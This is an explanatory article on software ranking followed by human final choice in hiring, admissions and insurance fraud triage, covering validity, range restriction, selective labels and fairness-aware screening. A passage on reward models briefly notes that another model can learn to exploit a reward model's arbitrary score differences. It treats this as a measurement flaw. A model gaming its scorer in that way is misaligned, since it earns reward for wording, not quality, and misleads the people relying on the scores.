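# Machine ranking with human final choice in hiring, college admissions and insurance fraud triage

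## How machine ranking followed by human choice works

Organisations that have to pick a few people or files from a large pool often divide the work between software and staff. The software scores and ranks every item, then a person reviews those near the top and decides. Many employers hire this way, some colleges admit students this way, and insurers use the same method to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. Here, *candidate* means a job applicant, a student or a claim.

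*Screening* narrows the pool to a list that someone will examine further, as when an employer cuts 300 applicants to 12 interviewees. *Selection* is the final choice, as when the employer hires one of the 12. The *shortlist* is the set of top-ranked candidates that passes from screening to selection, here the 12 interviewees. The *final reviewer* is the recruiter, admissions officer or fraud investigator who chooses from the shortlist.

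Screening and selection have different standards of success. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (2022), a machine-learning paper, points out that no screening rule can pass only qualified candidates unless the file fully determines who is qualified, which it generally doesn't. It therefore aims for a small shortlist with enough qualified candidates for a later, detailed evaluation to find. A shortlist can meet that goal even if its order is close to random.

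### The size of the pools and the spread of the software

Employers use software to make the first cut mainly because they receive so many applications. In *Recruiter Productivity*, written for the hiring-software company Ashby, Perry (2026) analysed 109 million applications and found that recruiters now handle 291 per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. Fortune (2026) reported that the average job advert on Greenhouse, another hiring platform, attracts about 254 applicants. The British Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) reported 141 applications per graduate role and 96 per apprenticeship.

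These averages describe few actual jobs. Metaview (2026), a vendor of screening software, analyzed public data on 784,361 jobs and found that roles opened in 2026 had drawn a mean of 180.6 applications but a median of only 45. At a minute each, 45 applications take less than an hour to read, so an employer with such a role hardly needs a ranking. But with that mean and median, the half of roles with the fewest applications can hold at most an eighth of all applications, so most applicants are in larger pools.

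Estimates of how many employers use AI for this work differ widely. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,500 American hiring managers, found much higher rates. In that survey, 87% said their company used AI in some part of recruitment, and 58% used it to screen résumés, up from 35% in 2025. (Resume Genius, which sells résumé-building software, says the comparison over time shows only the direction of change, because some of its questions were different.) Part of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from who answered and what they counted as AI. A widely repeated figure of "over 90%" comes from a 2021 survey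 of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. According to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), that figure covers only firms that already had a recruitment management system, and counts any use of the system to filter or rank.

SHRM's 27% looks like the most reliable estimate of the share of organisations that use such software. The share of applicants who encounter it is probably higher, because the largest employers are the most likely to use it and also receive the most applications.

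### One application, from submission to offer

Suppose someone applies for an analyst job at a large company. She uploads a résumé to an online portal, which breaks it into fields for degrees, employers, dates and skills. This step discards some information before any score is calculated. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied a Fortune 500 firm whose software standardised applications so thoroughly that recruiters generally saw neither the cover letter nor the layout of the résumé. The researchers' own model used even less detailed data. A recruiter could see that an applicant went to the University of Michigan, but the researchers' model used only the range in which the university ranked.

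Some vendors collect new data instead. The hiring-assessment company pymetrics had its clients' applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records for 2018 to 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each position, a model scored each applicant's gameplay from 0 to 1. The company's standard method labelled applicants who scored below 0.5 "do not recommend".

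The average position in those records drew 2,404 applications, and on average 41.8% of applications fell below the pass mark. A hiring manager was unlikely to consider those roughly 1,000 people per position, but the remaining 1,400 or so were still far more than anyone can interview. Some clients asked for finer grades, such as "highly recommend" or a division into fifths, which make the order among the passing candidates matter.

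Once the machine has ranked the candidates, the result depends on how a person reads the list. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on work with the HR department of a large European company, where officers aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. Some officers searched the whole pool, while others stopped once they had enough people who met the minimum requirements. The paper models these habits as two problems. In the "best-k" problem, the reader scores everyone and takes the k highest, so the order of the list makes no difference if the reader never tires. In the "good-k" problem, the reader stops after finding the first k candidates whose scores reach a threshold, ψ, so the order can decide the result. If two applicants both reach ψ and there is one place, the reader takes whoever comes first on the list and never opens the other file.

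Suppose our applicant is ranked near the top and gets an interview. At the firm in Li and colleagues' study, where recruiters worked without a ranking algorithm, each opening drew roughly 200 applicants. Recruiters rejected 95% of them on the résumé alone, and 90% of interviews ended without a hire, leaving about ten interviews and one hire per opening. Perry's 2026 data are similar. Employers interviewed 3.6% of applicants for technical roles and 4.7% for business roles, and made offers to 7.3% and 10.4% of the people they interviewed. The later rounds at Li and colleagues' firm included case exercises and meetings with future colleagues, after which the hiring team graded each candidate on a rubric and voted. The usual argument for keeping people at this stage is that they can find out things no form contains. *Investigating the Online Recruitment and Selection Journey of Novice Software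 Engineers* (2024) gives motivation and resilience as examples.

### The candidates nobody reads

An application can go unread because it fails a preset requirement, such as a licence or a work permit, or because its score falls below a cutoff. Even when the software rejects no one, an application can go unread because the reader stops before reaching it on the list.

This may explain why surveys on automatic rejection contradict each other. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), 65% of employers said AI rejects some candidates before any human review. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026) found that only 19% of hiring managers use AI to screen out applications before a person sees them. Workplace Journal's *A third of managers rely on applicant tracking systems* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 37% let ordinary applicant tracking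 software remove people on preset criteria, while 49% used it to organise and rank applicants but personally reviewed most résumés. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that the résumé company Enhancv interviewed 25 American recruiters, and 92% said their systems do not automatically reject anyone for formatting or content. Those recruiters blamed the volume and timing of applications instead.

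All of these numbers come from companies that sell help with résumés, and 25 interviews is a small sample. But the answers conflict less than they seem to, because a recruiter can truthfully deny that the software rejects people and still leave the bottom two thirds of the list unopened. Pool size also affects whether low-ranked applicants are considered. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because no one can read 2,404 applications by hand. They also cite earlier work on smaller pools, in which employers shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of the ranking.

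### Where the scores come from

One way to build a score is to train a model on past outcomes. Li and colleagues' standard model uses the results of earlier interviews to estimate the probability that the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed her. It therefore predicts a human decision made later in the process, which is not quite the same as predicting good work. The researchers had performance ratings and promotions for only a small subset of the people hired.

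Another way is to train on the screening decisions themselves. Li and colleagues also built a model of this kind, which predicts who gets an interview, to stand in for the recruiters. Such a model can apply the recruiters' habits to any number of files, but it cannot correct those habits. The pymetrics models are a mixed case. The employer picked at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples, and pymetrics took random profiles from its database as negative ones. This trains a model to distinguish people who resemble the chosen staff from people in general, but not to rank two applicants who both resemble the staff. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the scores predicted success in the job.

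Language models make a third method possible, one that needs no data on past hires. The model reads each file and grades how well it fits written criteria. Metaview describes a product of this kind. Its software drafts a profile of the ideal candidate from the job description, the recruiter edits and approves the profile, and the software sorts applicants into groups and gives reasons. It never rejects anyone by itself. With this method, people do part of their work before the ranking, by choosing the criteria. In IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*, a recruiting manager at the cybersecurity company Huntress, which gets between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role, says she checks whether such a tool is picking up the right signals, adds criteria where it is not, and reviews the results again.

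According to Metaview's own figures, recruiters advanced 17.2% of the candidates its software rated a great fit and 5.6% of those it rated a poor fit. The company's chief executive points out that this is weak evidence of how well the software works, because the recruiters could see the ratings when they decided.

### Measuring a score, and the outcomes that are missing

Better evidence would compare the score with a later outcome. *Validity* is the correlation between a score and the outcome it is meant to predict. If test scores correlate at 0.3 with supervisors' ratings a year later, the test has a validity of 0.3. *Precision at k* covers only the top of the list and is the share of the k highest-ranked cases that turn out to be what was sought. If 30 of the 100 most suspicious claims prove fraudulent, precision at 100 is 30%. Because validity describes the whole pool, a ranking can have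 high validity even when its top 20 are in no useful order.

Both measures are limited by *selective labels*, meaning that outcomes are known only for the candidates someone chose. A company that turned down 190 of 200 applicants doesn't know how those 190 would have done. The standard example, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from earlier work, is bail. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have come back for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring, student placement and financial auditing among the fields where researchers have encountered the problem.

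Missing outcomes distort a model's training because it learns only from people whom earlier reviewers let through. They also make a new ranking hard to test, because the company has no outcome for a highly ranked person it never interviewed. In a 2026 Greenhouse survey reported by IT Brew, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified people. Selective labels probably leave recruiters with little evidence for such confidence.

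Li and colleagues use three partial remedies together because each has a different weakness. First, they compare the algorithm's scores with hiring results among the applicants who got interviews. This gives recruiters no credit for screening out applicants who would not have been hired. Second, they reweight the data, so if applicants with a certain profile had a one in twenty chance of an interview, each one who got it counts twenty times. This works only if recruiters did not act on relevant information missing from the data, which is plausible at a firm where they never met the applicants. Third, they use the fact that the firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were more lenient than others. Similar applicants therefore got or missed interviews by luck, which comes closer to an experiment.

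### College admissions and insurance claims

A college fills hundreds or thousands of places at once, so many of its decisions depend on tiny differences in score. If scores follow a bell curve and the pools are the same size, a cutoff that admits the top 10% has about twelve times as many candidates within a given small distance of it as a cutoff that admits the top 0.5%.

Admissions officers are also composing a class, so the value of admitting one more engineer or cellist depends on who else is coming. A score that rates applicants one at a time cannot account for that. Alvarez and colleagues handle a simple version by requiring that some minimum fraction of the k chosen candidates belong to a given group, but real classes involve many such goals at once. Some admitted students will go elsewhere, so the college has to make more offers than it has places. It learns students' grades and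 whether they graduate only years later, and only for those who enrolled. Li and colleagues note that algorithms have been used less in college admissions than in hiring, but add that rules of thumb, such as relying on an institution's name, can work much like an algorithm.

In insurance, claims are ranked from most to least suspicious, so a high position counts against the claimant. Fraud is rare. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and a team can investigate 200. If the team picked claims at random, it would expect to find two frauds. If a model places 60 of the 100 frauds in its top 200, precision at 200 is 30%. That is thirty times better than chance, but 140 of the 200 investigations still concern honest customers, and 40 frauds go uninvestigated.

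The final reviewer's work also differs, since a job interviewer mostly makes another prediction, whereas a fraud investigator can check the machine's guess against invoices, statements and repair records, though these don't always provide proof. Employers reject applicants whose files go unread, but insurers normally pay unread claims, which the data then list as ordinary. Selective labels are more misleading in insurance because an undetected fraud looks exactly like an honest claim, and a model trained on those records learns to treat it as one.

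In all three sectors, it matters how far the machine's ranking can be trusted and what the human adds beyond that point. A score may separate the top tenth of a pool from the rest but be of little use within that tenth, partly because its correlation with quality falls within a narrow band of scores, an effect statisticians call range restriction. An interviewer who sets a case exercise, or an investigator who telephones the garage, adds information that wasn't used in the score. A reviewer may add very little by looking at the same fields for thirty seconds with the ranking on the screen.

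## Why a score separates strong from weak better than it orders the strong

When a machine scores two candidates, the chance that the higher scorer is the better of the two depends on the score's validity and on the gap between the scores. At the validities hiring tests reach in practice, an employer can infer a good deal from a wide gap but very little from the narrow gaps that separate most candidates on a shortlist.

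### From validity to the chance of a correct order

The calculation puts score and quality on a common scale, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures spread. A score of +2 lies two of these units above the pool's average, and about one candidate in 44 scores higher.) It also assumes that score and quality are jointly normal. This means that both follow a bell curve, that average quality rises in a straight line with the score, and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. If the validity is r, then

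quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

The noise stands for everything about a candidate's quality that the score misses. It also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is unrelated to the score. For two candidates whose scores differ by d, quality differs on average by r·d in favour of the higher scorer. But each candidate brings separate noise, and the two variances add up, so the real difference scatters around r·d with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r²)). The higher scorer is therefore truly better with probability

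Φ(r·d / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

With a validity of 0.5, scores of +1.5 and −1.5 are in the right order about 89% of the time. Scores of +2.0 and +1.5 are in the right order about 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

The same formula applies across the whole scale. Scores of +0.25 and −0.25 also differ by half a unit, and their order is also right 58% of the time. Neighbours in the ranking are further apart at the top than in the crowded middle. In a pool of 1,000, the best and second-best scores differ by about 0.3 on average, while two neighbours in the middle differ by about 0.0025. Even so, the top scorer is better than the runner-up only about 55% of the time. This is a reason to distrust the order of any group of candidates with close scores, and it matters at the top because the organisation has to choose there.

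This applies less well to insurance. A claim is either fraudulent or honest, and a list of 50 real frauds needs no further ordering, except perhaps by the money at stake.

### Range restriction inside the shortlist

A shortlist is a narrow band of scores, and a correlation falls when the band narrows. Let u be the spread of scores inside the band divided by the spread in the whole pool. The part of quality that follows the score shrinks with u, while the noise stays as large as before. The correlation inside the band is then

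r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tabulates u for different cutoffs, where u is the standard deviation of scores among those selected divided by that of the whole pool. It is 0.60 if an employer keeps the top half of the scores, 0.41 for the top tenth and 0.31 for the top hundredth. A validity of 0.50 in the whole pool then falls to about 0.33 in the top half, 0.23 in the top tenth and 0.18 in the top hundredth. The score therefore accounts for 25% of the variance in quality across the pool but only about 5% of it among the top tenth.

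Quality varies much more than scores do within the top tenth of candidates by score. At a validity of 0.5, average quality in this group is about 0.88 standard deviations above the pool's average, but the spread of quality is still 89% of the spread in the whole pool. The score correctly orders two candidates drawn at random from the whole pool two times in three, but only about 57% of the time when both come from the top tenth.

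The same formulas give these results for other validities:

| Validity in the whole pool | +1.5 against −1.5 in the right order | +2.0 against +1.5 in the right order | Correlation within the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75% | 54% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 58% | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 98% | 64% | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 77% | 0.65 |

Even a score with a validity of 0.9, far higher than any in hiring, would misorder roughly one in four close pairs.

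Range restriction can also mislead an employer who checks a score against the later performance of its hires. If the correlation is 0.23, the employer might drop the tool as nearly useless, but a score with a validity of 0.50 among all applicants would produce a correlation that low among the top-scoring tenth.

### The dispute over how valid hiring scores are

Psychologists who study hiring have long corrected for this effect by adjusting the correlation among employees upwards to estimate the correlation among all applicants. They disagree about how large the correction should be.

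The correction requires the spread of scores in the applicant pool, which most studies lack because they test people who already work for the employer. Researchers pooling many studies often took the correction from the few with applicant data and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues describe a European meta-analysis of 120 studies of cognitive ability tests, only 20 of which had enough data to estimate the restriction. Its corrections, including one for unreliable performance ratings, raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62. But 78% of the studies covered current employees, whom employers had probably chosen by some other method, such as an interview. Selecting on an interview narrows the spread of test scores only slightly. If the interview and the test correlate at 0.5 and the employer hires 30% of applicants, the spread of test scores among those hired is still about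 90% of the spread among applicants.

Sackett and colleagues removed the corrections they considered unjustified and estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.31, down from the standard estimate of 0.51. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers follow a scoring guide, had the highest validity, at 0.42. Unstructured interviews had a validity of 0.19.

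Other psychologists objected. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* points out that most of the new estimates are uncorrected, and calls the advice to leave studies of current employees uncorrected "sensational". Critics also note that employers often re-validate tests they already use for hiring, and the restriction among current staff can then be large. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, and that omitting it does little harm where the restriction is small. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, trace some of the overcorrection to using national norms instead of the spread in local applicant pools. The argument continued in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive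 ability testing*, affirmed the evidence for using such tests in hiring and admissions.

The dispute over whether validity is 0.51 or 0.31 matters little for ordering a shortlist. Scores of +2.0 and +1.5 are in the right order 58% of the time if validity is 0.51 and 55% of the time if it is 0.31. The dispute matters much more for candidates who are far apart. Scores of +1.5 and −1.5 are in the right order 90% of the time at the higher validity and 76% at the lower.

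Machine-learning scores seem to fall in the same range. Campion's (2025) review, *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, found that they predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests, whose validity it puts at about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. The 0.5 in the worked examples therefore slightly overstates the machine's accuracy.

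### The luckiest errors reach the top

Joint normality is a favourable assumption for the top of a ranking, because under it a higher score always means higher expected quality. Even then, extreme scores are partly luck. At a validity of 0.5, candidates who score +3 have an average quality of +1.5, and the rest of their lead comes from errors in their favour.

A score can separate strong candidates from weak ones on average and still put mostly weak candidates at the very top, if weak candidates' scores vary more. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of both. Strong candidates score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and weak candidates score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among those who score above 2, about 64% are strong. The share falls to 50% above 3 and 26% above 4.

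Hiring records can rarely show whether this happens, because of selective labels. Research on language models doesn't have this problem, because a researcher can generate thousands of answers to a maths question, check which are right, and rank them all with a *reward model*, a program trained to score answers. Keeping the highest-scoring of n answers is called *best-of-n selection*, and it works like hiring the top-ranked applicant without an interview.

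*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested several leading reward models on pools of 10,000 answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, as in the invented pool. One of the smaller reward models did not show this difference in variance. As n grew, the chance that at least one of the n answers was correct rose quickly, but the accuracy of the top-scored answer often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell.

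Failures of this kind also depend on the scorer's input. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examined the top 1%, 5% and 10% of scores on maths problems. In one setting with an "answer-only" input, the selection failed, and the top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest and contained fewer equations. A masked version of the input reversed the difference in correctness between the top-scored answers and the rest. An employer therefore can't assume that a tool's top ranks are good or bad without testing it on the kind of applications the employer receives.

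### Ceilings, rare examples and polished applications

Many scales can't distinguish between the strongest candidates. If a test is easy enough for 30 applicants to get full marks, it can't rank those 30. Language models that grade on a fixed scale have a similar problem because they give mostly high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models rate answers to 5,000 prompts on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The ratings bunched near the top, which the paper attributes to most answers looking strong when judged one at a time. The ratings also changed from run to run, so some of the order near the top was due to chance.

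Scarce training data is another cause. A firm that has made 200 hires and considers one in 50 of them outstanding has only four outstanding examples to learn from. The pymetrics method could not have singled out even those four, because it treated all the chosen employees as equally good examples. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shortage in training language models, where a model rarely produces excellent answers for a reward model to learn from. Developers can take excellent answers from a stronger system, but a reward model trained on them may learn to give high scores to that system's superficial habits rather than to quality.

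Applications have also become more alike. Campion warns that applicants can now use language models to write any narrative part of an application. If most of them do, weak writing no longer identifies weak applicants, and the software has to rank files near the top that differ mainly in phrasing.

Reward models are good at telling good answers from bad. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best of them agree with human preferences 94% of the time on one standard test and 84% on a harder one. But they also give different scores to equally good answers, and the paper shows that another model can learn to exploit these differences, so they are not just random noise. In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", mean the same thing, but a reward model scored one at 7.469 and the other at 7.719.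 A common training method then treats the higher-scoring answer as better and widens the gap, which teaches the model to reward wording. A hiring model with the same flaw would consistently prefer one style of résumé among equally good applicants, which is less fair than drawing lots.

### Tests on close and strong candidates

The most direct test on a hiring platform is *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM, the hiring-software company Workable and Lancaster University. They used real job descriptions and anonymised profiles, with a pool of 1,000 candidates and a shortlist of 50 for each job. They rescored each profile repeatedly, each time hiding randomly chosen features, to get a range of scores for every candidate. They then drew scores from those ranges many times to see which ranks each candidate could plausibly take. Most candidates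 were indistinguishable from one another, and the best formed clusters with no clear order inside them.

The researchers also compared the platform's ordinary top 50 with the top 50 by average rank across the draws. Their overlap figures for 16 job listings imply that the two lists shared 41 names in the best case, about 13 in the middle of the range, and none in the worst case.

That result is more pessimistic than the arithmetic predicts, since it casts doubt on who gets onto the shortlist as well as on the order within it. But hiding parts of a profile is a rough way to measure uncertainty. A candidate whose case rests on one rare qualification will drop whenever the software hides it, even if the original score was right. The researchers had no job outcomes to check the rankings against. In a simulation where they knew the true order, though, ranking by average position recovered it better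 than ranking by a single noisy score.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's grades, on a scale from 0 to 100, with reference scores for four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, the correlation was 0.47. Among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts drawing better answers than others. The answer GPT-5 graded highest was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Choosing by GPT-5's grades captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

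Much of this weakness came from GPT-5's coarse grading. It used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same grade in 67% of pairs. Landesberg then showed it two answers side by side and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate grades had tied although one answer was better, GPT-5 chose the better one 78.5% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the two answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

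These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and the gains did not carry over to every test with four answers. Still, 66% on close pairs is well above chance. An employer could have software compare every pair on a shortlist of 50, which takes 1,225 comparisons, and would probably get a better order than by grading each candidate separately and sorting by grade.

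Side-by-side comparison also exposes doubtful cases. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models compare a more relevant passage with a less relevant one, in both orders. Between 24% and 45% of the comparisons ended in a tie, largely because the models switched their choice when the order changed. Consistent choices were right at least 85% of the time, and up to 93% for one model. The models' reported confidence was much less helpful. For one model, it averaged 0.979 when the answer was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

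Developers can also build a scorer specifically for the top of the range. Zhang and colleagues worked with rubrics, which are weighted checklists of what a good answer should contain. They took the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt, asked a language model what distinguished them, added the distinction to the rubric, and repeated this. They then trained a model with the resulting scores and compared it with a stronger one. On health questions, the model trained with the original rubric won 21.7% of comparisons. Refining the rubric on a pair of good answers raised this to 22.4%, a pair of great answers to 26.5%, and four varied pairs of great answers to 34.4%. This evidence is indirect because it measures the trained model, not the order the rubric produced. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. Still, the results suggest that some of the weakness at the top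 comes from what developers choose to train on.

### A person reading the same file

The arithmetic also applies to a final reviewer who reads the same file as the machine. The reviewer's opinion is another score with its own validity, and even careful reading cannot recover qualities that left no trace in the file. A person may notice some things that software misses. Recruiters in a focus group run by Nair and colleagues said they read between the lines, and that a CV built around measurable results can suggest structured thinking. But what they notice probably adds little information. Campion reports that machine-learning scores agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, with correlations of about 0.60.

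New information has a larger effect. For the two candidates with scores of +2.0 and +1.5 and a validity of 0.5, the machine's order is right 58% of the time. Suppose the employer interviews both and combines score and interview with the best possible weights, and the interview measures something unrelated to the score. The employer then picks the better candidate about 67% of the time with a structured interview, whose validity Sackett and colleagues estimate at 0.42, but only about 60% of the time with an unstructured one, at 0.19. In practice interviews overlap with other measures, so the real gains would be smaller. The calculation is the same whether a person or an AI system conducts the interview.

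### Formulas against experts

The calculation also assumes that someone weights the score and the interview correctly. Research going back to the 1940s indicates that people are bad at this. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways to turn facts about someone into a prediction. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed rule such as an equation combines them. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

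The gap between formulas and experts is larger in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues gathered 25 samples from 17 studies in which an expert and a formula predicted the same outcome for workers or students. For job performance, the formulas had an average validity of 0.44 and the experts 0.28. At those validities, the formulas would put a random pair of candidates in the correct order 65% of the time and the experts 59%. For students' grades, the validities were 0.58 and 0.48. The gap was narrower for promotion at work, at 0.42 against 0.36, and almost disappeared for academic outcomes other than grades, such as finishing the degree.

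The usual explanation is that assessors weigh evidence inconsistently. An assessor may give a lot of weight to past achievements for one applicant and hardly any for the next. Researchers can estimate the average weights behind an expert's past judgements and build an equation from them. Kuncel and colleagues cite work showing that this equation predicts better than the expert does. If experts departed from their usual weights because they had spotted something important, the equation would do worse. Studies have found that experts add little or nothing beyond such equations.

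In many of the studies Kuncel and colleagues collected, the expert had more information about the applicants than the formula did, but still predicted less well. This weakens the case for justifying a human final step by the new information it brings in. However, some of the formulas owed their advantage partly to people, because their inputs included interview ratings and assessors' marks for practical exercises. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that people are good at gathering information but poor at combining it. If so, an employer should have the interviewer rate each answer, then use a formula to add the ratings to the earlier score.

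The studies have small samples, and most predate modern hiring software by decades. In a 1964 study of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted better than the formula, with a validity of 0.74 against 0.54. The studies also compared experts and formulas across everyone they assessed, not within a shortlist the formula had already picked. The formula has much less predictive power within such a shortlist because it has already been used to select the candidates, so its lead over a good interviewer could shrink or disappear.

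Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) find that practitioners seldom use mechanical combination, although it matches or beats holistic judgement. *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014) advocates mechanical combination but still recommends that employers use an algorithm to narrow the field and then make the final choice themselves.

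## How the ranking should change when a human is expected to choose next

An employer that uses software to cut 300 applicants to 12 interviewees is screening, but the software may rank applicants as if the employer were going to hire all 12. *Goal Orientation for Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that nearly all algorithms designed to reduce bias in selection make this assumption. It shows that screening and final selection need different rankings, even with the same data and shortlist length.

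### The two objectives

In the model, x is all the information the machine has about a candidate, such as test scores and past jobs. y is the candidate's quality, such as later job performance, which nobody knows yet. Candidates with the same x differ in quality, and E[y | x] is their average quality.

If the machine's choice is final, everyone it picks gets a job, so each pick's quality counts. The best rule is then to rank candidates by expected quality, E[y | x], and take them from the top until the places are filled.

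Now suppose an interview follows. The model assumes that the interview reveals y exactly, and that the employer hires people whose quality reaches a bar, y0. A shortlisted candidate who falls below the bar costs the employer an interview but does no harm to the quality of the hires. If interviews are cheap, so that only the number of hires is limited, the machine should rank candidates by

E[y | y ≥ y0, x]

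which is the average quality of people with record x who would pass the interview.

Xu and Zhang illustrate the difference with two candidates. The quality of people with Alice's record follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, written N(5,1). Half the people with Bob's record are weak, with quality N(3,1), and half are strong, with quality N(6,1). Bob might be a career changer with one spectacular project and no relevant degree.

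Alice's average quality is 5 and Bob's is 4.5, so a machine that selects should rank Alice first. If an interview with a bar of 4.5 follows, Alice passes 69% of the time, and her average quality when she passes is 5.5. Bob passes only 50% of the time, but 93% of his passes come from the strong half, so his average quality when he passes is 6.1. A machine that screens should therefore rank Bob first.

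If an employer had to hire Bob without an interview, he would turn out to be weak half the time. An interview lets the employer turn him down if he is weak and still hire him if he is strong. Alice's quality varies less, so the employer has less to gain from interviewing her. In the University of Florida article about the research, *To hire the right job candidate, humans and machines should clear up*, Xu says that an AI system that isn't told about the interviews may pick "good, but safe, choices".

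This works only if the human learns something about y that x does not contain. An admissions officer who rereads the same file can't tell which kind of Bob has applied, so expected quality remains the right basis for the ranking.

### Bias within the minority group

Xu and Zhang developed the model mainly to study fairness. American employers often check the *adverse-impact ratio*, which is the selection rate of minority candidates divided by that of majority candidates. A fairness-aware algorithm seeks the highest quality it can get while keeping this ratio above some level. Because anti-discrimination law bars the algorithm from using a candidate's group, it has to work from the probability that someone with record x belongs to the minority. The best selection rule then ranks candidates by

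E[y | x] + λ × Pr(minority | x)

where the weight λ grows as the required ratio rises.

The second term gives candidates a bonus for having records typical of the minority. A strong minority candidate whose record looks like those of the majority gets a small bonus and can lose a place to a weaker minority candidate with a more typical record.

In a second example, both groups are equally good, but minority candidates score one point lower on a test than majority candidates of the same quality. Alice scores 3 and Bob scores 6, so Bob is probably better whichever group each belongs to. But under the paper's assumptions, Alice has a 68% chance of being a minority candidate and Bob has a 32% chance. When λ is 10, the bonus outweighs Bob's lead in quality, so the selection rule ranks Alice first.

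The screening rule makes both terms conditional on passing the interview, which puts Bob ahead of Alice. If he belongs to the majority, he will almost certainly fail the high bar in this example, and the employer will have wasted only an interview. If he belongs to the minority, he is a better hire than Alice.

This solution relies on the model's ideal interviewer holding minority and majority candidates to different standards. The algorithm no longer needs to favour records that look typical of the minority only because a person takes group membership into account later. An American employer would have trouble instructing interviewers to do this. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, point out that US employment law prohibits quotas on final hires.

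Xu and Zhang also prove how much quality the selection rule can lose. They measure the gap in average quality between majority and minority candidates with similar records, in standard deviations. With a required ratio of 0.8 and a gap of at most 0.5, the rule loses at least 10% of the attainable quality in some pools when only a tiny share of candidates is chosen. With a gap of up to 1, the loss can exceed 30%. The theorem shows only that such pools exist, so an ordinary pool may lose much less.

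### The simulation and the test on employee records

To study more typical pools, Xu and Zhang simulated applicants using published correlations between hiring tests and job performance. The algorithm had measures of each applicant's past experience, cognitive ability, conscientiousness and integrity. In some conditions it chose the hires alone. In others it shortlisted two or three times as many people as the employer needed, and the employer chose among them using a structured interview with a validity of 0.30.

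The researchers compared each process with an ideal one that could use each candidate's group. The quality of the hires fell short of the ideal by an average of 17.7% when the algorithm chose alone and 1.77% with the interview. The gap was widest under strict fairness requirements. In one of the hardest conditions, with 60% minority candidates and a required ratio of 0.9, the algorithm alone reached an average quality of 0.17 out of a possible 0.35. With the interview and a shortlist of twice as many candidates as hires, it reached 0.37 out of a possible 0.40.

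Even a fairly weak interview can therefore undo most of the damage done by a fairness-constrained ranking. But this simulation compares having an interview with not having one, so it cannot show whether a screening ranking works better than a selection ranking when an interview follows both.

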